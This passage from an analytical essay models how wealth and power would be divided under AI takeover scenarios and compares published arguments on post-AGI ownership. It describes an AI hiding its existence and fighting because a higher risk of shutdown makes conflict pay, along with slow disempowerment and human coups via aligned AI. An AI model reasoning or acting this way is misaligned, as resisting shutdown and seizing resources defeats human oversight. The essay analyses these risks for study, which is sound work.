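How plausible it is that B controls A depends on how many people B includes. In the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies*, one commenter doubts that the head of an AI company could make its systems obey him alone. He would have to replace the alignment staff with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy him along with everyone else. The new staff would then need perhaps months to retrain the models without anyone alerting the government, and the company would need a lead that no combination of rivals could overcome. Another participant replies that this argument is about one man acting against his company. A whole company that aligned its AI to its own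 interests at the world's expense wouldn't need to deceive its own staff. In the toy world, both cases count as B, and C's share is the same.

### Which model fits which takeover

**A sudden takeover by one AI.** This is a contest with a high $m$, followed by first possession with no rivals left, so A's share would be close to 100%. The fixed-shares model is a poor guide here because holding the other 99% of resources doesn't help against an opponent that has kept its existence secret. In Saklakov's game, such a conflict could start abruptly because an AI that expects humans to attack faces a higher risk of shutdown and so gains more by fighting. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per period raises the loss it would accept in order to fight from about 49 periods' worth of reward to about 90. Evidence for this model would include one system with a long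 lead over all others, or attacks that work on most targets once they work on one. Cheap and effective defences would be evidence against it.

**A slow shift among many AIs.** The growth model fits this scenario best, with A standing for many separate owners. The main measure is how much of the value created by new companies goes to people who were already investors, and how much goes to accounts that an AI system controls. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts that people will lose practical control of companies before they lose ownership, because managers know more than shareholders and AI managers would know far more. It also predicts that human political power on Earth will outlast human economic power. A survey of who owns shares could therefore miss the shift early on, and one of who governs could keep missing it until late in the process.

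Fixed shares would be the better model if small investors consistently earned the same returns as large ones and AI-run businesses paid out everything they earned. The argument for frozen wealth in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* requires roughly these conditions, since it assumes that everyone gets equally good investment advice.

**A seizure of power by a human group.** The contest rows of the last table apply, with B in control of A. The outcome depends on how many people have to cooperate to change whom the AI obeys, and on whether outsiders can detect the change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes such a coup from a slower route, in which markets shift influence from everyone else to a few owners and officials without anybody planning it. The growth row describes the slower route if A belongs to B. C has 4.5% after 50 years, and less every year after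 that.

**A negotiated settlement.** Bargaining is the right model only while each side has something the other wants or fears. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on humans, instead of tracking capability alone. The damage humans could do if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI can produce, should also be tracked. If both fall towards zero, the agreement will get closer to the result of a fight that A would win.

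Barnett's 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a choice that could lead to such a settlement. If AIs ask for autonomy, people could tighten their control, or they could grant it and try to bring AIs into the legal system, with rights such as owning themselves and making contracts. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights.

In the toy world, a deal's effect on final shares depends on which resources it covers. If the three divided only today's single unit, in the proportions of the bargaining row, and their wealth then grew at the rates in the first table, A would have 76% of their combined wealth within ten years. The 99 unclaimed units would still be open to whoever reached them.

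First possession can apply after any kind of takeover. Even a coup or a treaty leaves some resources unclaimed, and the other models don't cover who gets them. Self-replicating factories in space under one party's control would be evidence for first possession, provided early claims can be defended. If conquest proved easy, first claims would determine only each party's starting position in the fighting.

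### Two disagreements traced to the model

Trammell and Patel predict that the richest savers and their heirs will end up owning nearly everything. *Dos Capital*, a direct reply, concludes that the AIs would end up with all the capital. The two agree on most of the argument, including that full automation would send nearly all income to the owners of capital and that the best investors would pull ahead without limit. *Dos Capital* even grants that the conclusion about heirs is "basic math" given a list of unstated assumptions.

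The models differ in who can own resources. Trammell and Patel include only humans as owners. In the toy world, this removes A from the growth row and leaves B with 55% and C with 45%. If A is included, with a hundredth of the original wealth and the highest growth rate, it gets 90%, even though the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, which names Trammell's essay among its targets, objects to a different step, arguing that property depends on power. This objection replaces the growth model with a contest. The distinction matters in practice because a law against AI ownership would answer the first objection (if AIs obeyed it in substance) but not the second. Trammell and Patel do say that they aim to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated world, and *Post-AGI Economics* doesn't object to narrow models of that kind as long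 as readers don't mistake them for forecasts.

The second disagreement is about the slow shift. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the human share of income will stay constant. If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income, and humans own the capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Humans as a whole would still be in charge, but with extreme inequality among them.

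*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* starts from the same peaceful position, with humans owning all the capital, but predicts that the human share will dwindle towards zero because owners never capture all the value their capital creates. To do so, they would have to charge each user of capital the most that user could pay. Feudal landlords came close, because a field's yield was predictable and every tenant needed land. They could not do the same to factory owners, who knew far better than the landlords what a factory on the site would earn. AI businesses in new industries would have the same advantage over human investors, and could reinvest what they kept.

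The essay uses a 1% loss per round as a deliberately mild example. Its actual guess is that incumbents keep less than half of the value in each round, which would leave them with a share below 4% after five rounds. Faster growth would also shorten the rounds.

So the authors part at the point where an AI either does or doesn't keep something for itself. A tax could bring them closer together. Suppose human owners lose 1% of their share each round, and a tax returns a fraction $\tau$ of all AI holdings to humans. The human share $h$ then settles where the two flows are equal:

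$$0.01\,h = \tau(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{\tau}{0.01+\tau}.$$

With no tax, $h$ goes to zero. A tax of 1% a round stops the decline at one half, and a tax of 9% stops it at 90%. The same growth model can therefore produce both predictions, and the dispute becomes whether humans will still control a state that can collect the tax. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they will if alignment is solved, but makes the claim with much less confidence if it isn't.

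### Averaging over models

Someone who is unsure which model is right can give each one a probability and average the shares. With equal weight on all seven rows of the first table, A expects 49%, B 14% and C 36%. But equal weights are arbitrary. The contest appears twice only because the table lists two values of $m$, and adding a third would shift the average further towards A.

It is better to weight the scenarios first and then pick a model for each. We can model the sudden takeover with the $m = 3$ contest, the slow one with growth, the human one with the $m = 3$ contest and B in control of A, and the settlement with bargaining. If the four are equally likely, the expected shares are 56% for A, 34% for B and 10% for C. C's share drops from 36% to 10% because this average leaves out the rows for fixed shares and equal division, which describe worlds where nobody takes over. Those rows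 belong only in an estimate of the future as a whole.

Uncertainty about a number inside a model should be handled the same way, by averaging the outputs. If A's growth rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, its share after 50 years is either 0.5% or 90%, which averages to 45%. Putting the average rate of 12.5% into the formula gives only 18%, which is too low because exponential growth makes the high case count for far more than the low one.

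New evidence should shift the weights in proportion to how probable it was under each model. For example, someone might consider growth and fixed shares equally likely and then see large investors outperform small ones for a decade. If that was four times as probable under growth, the weights become 80% for growth and 20% for fixed shares.

*Post-AGI Economics* gives a reason to keep every weight modest. If an analysis depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Some assumptions are clearly correlated, though. A world in which AIs respect contracts is more likely to be one in which they pay taxes. If all ten were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 60%. *Post-AGI Economics* also warns that some economic models combine assumptions that make each other less likely, which lowers the chance that they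 all hold.

An average share is also not always the right thing to calculate. C's share in the first average is 36%, but none of the seven rules gives C that share. Two give it at least 90%, and the other five give it at most 26%. This doesn't matter to someone whose values are linear in resources. For someone with the diminishing value function of the previous section, even C's worst result in the first table, 1.9%, is worth about 81% of having everything. That person can nearly ignore the choice among these seven rules, and should worry instead about rules that could leave C with nothing, such as the jungle economy, and how likely those are.
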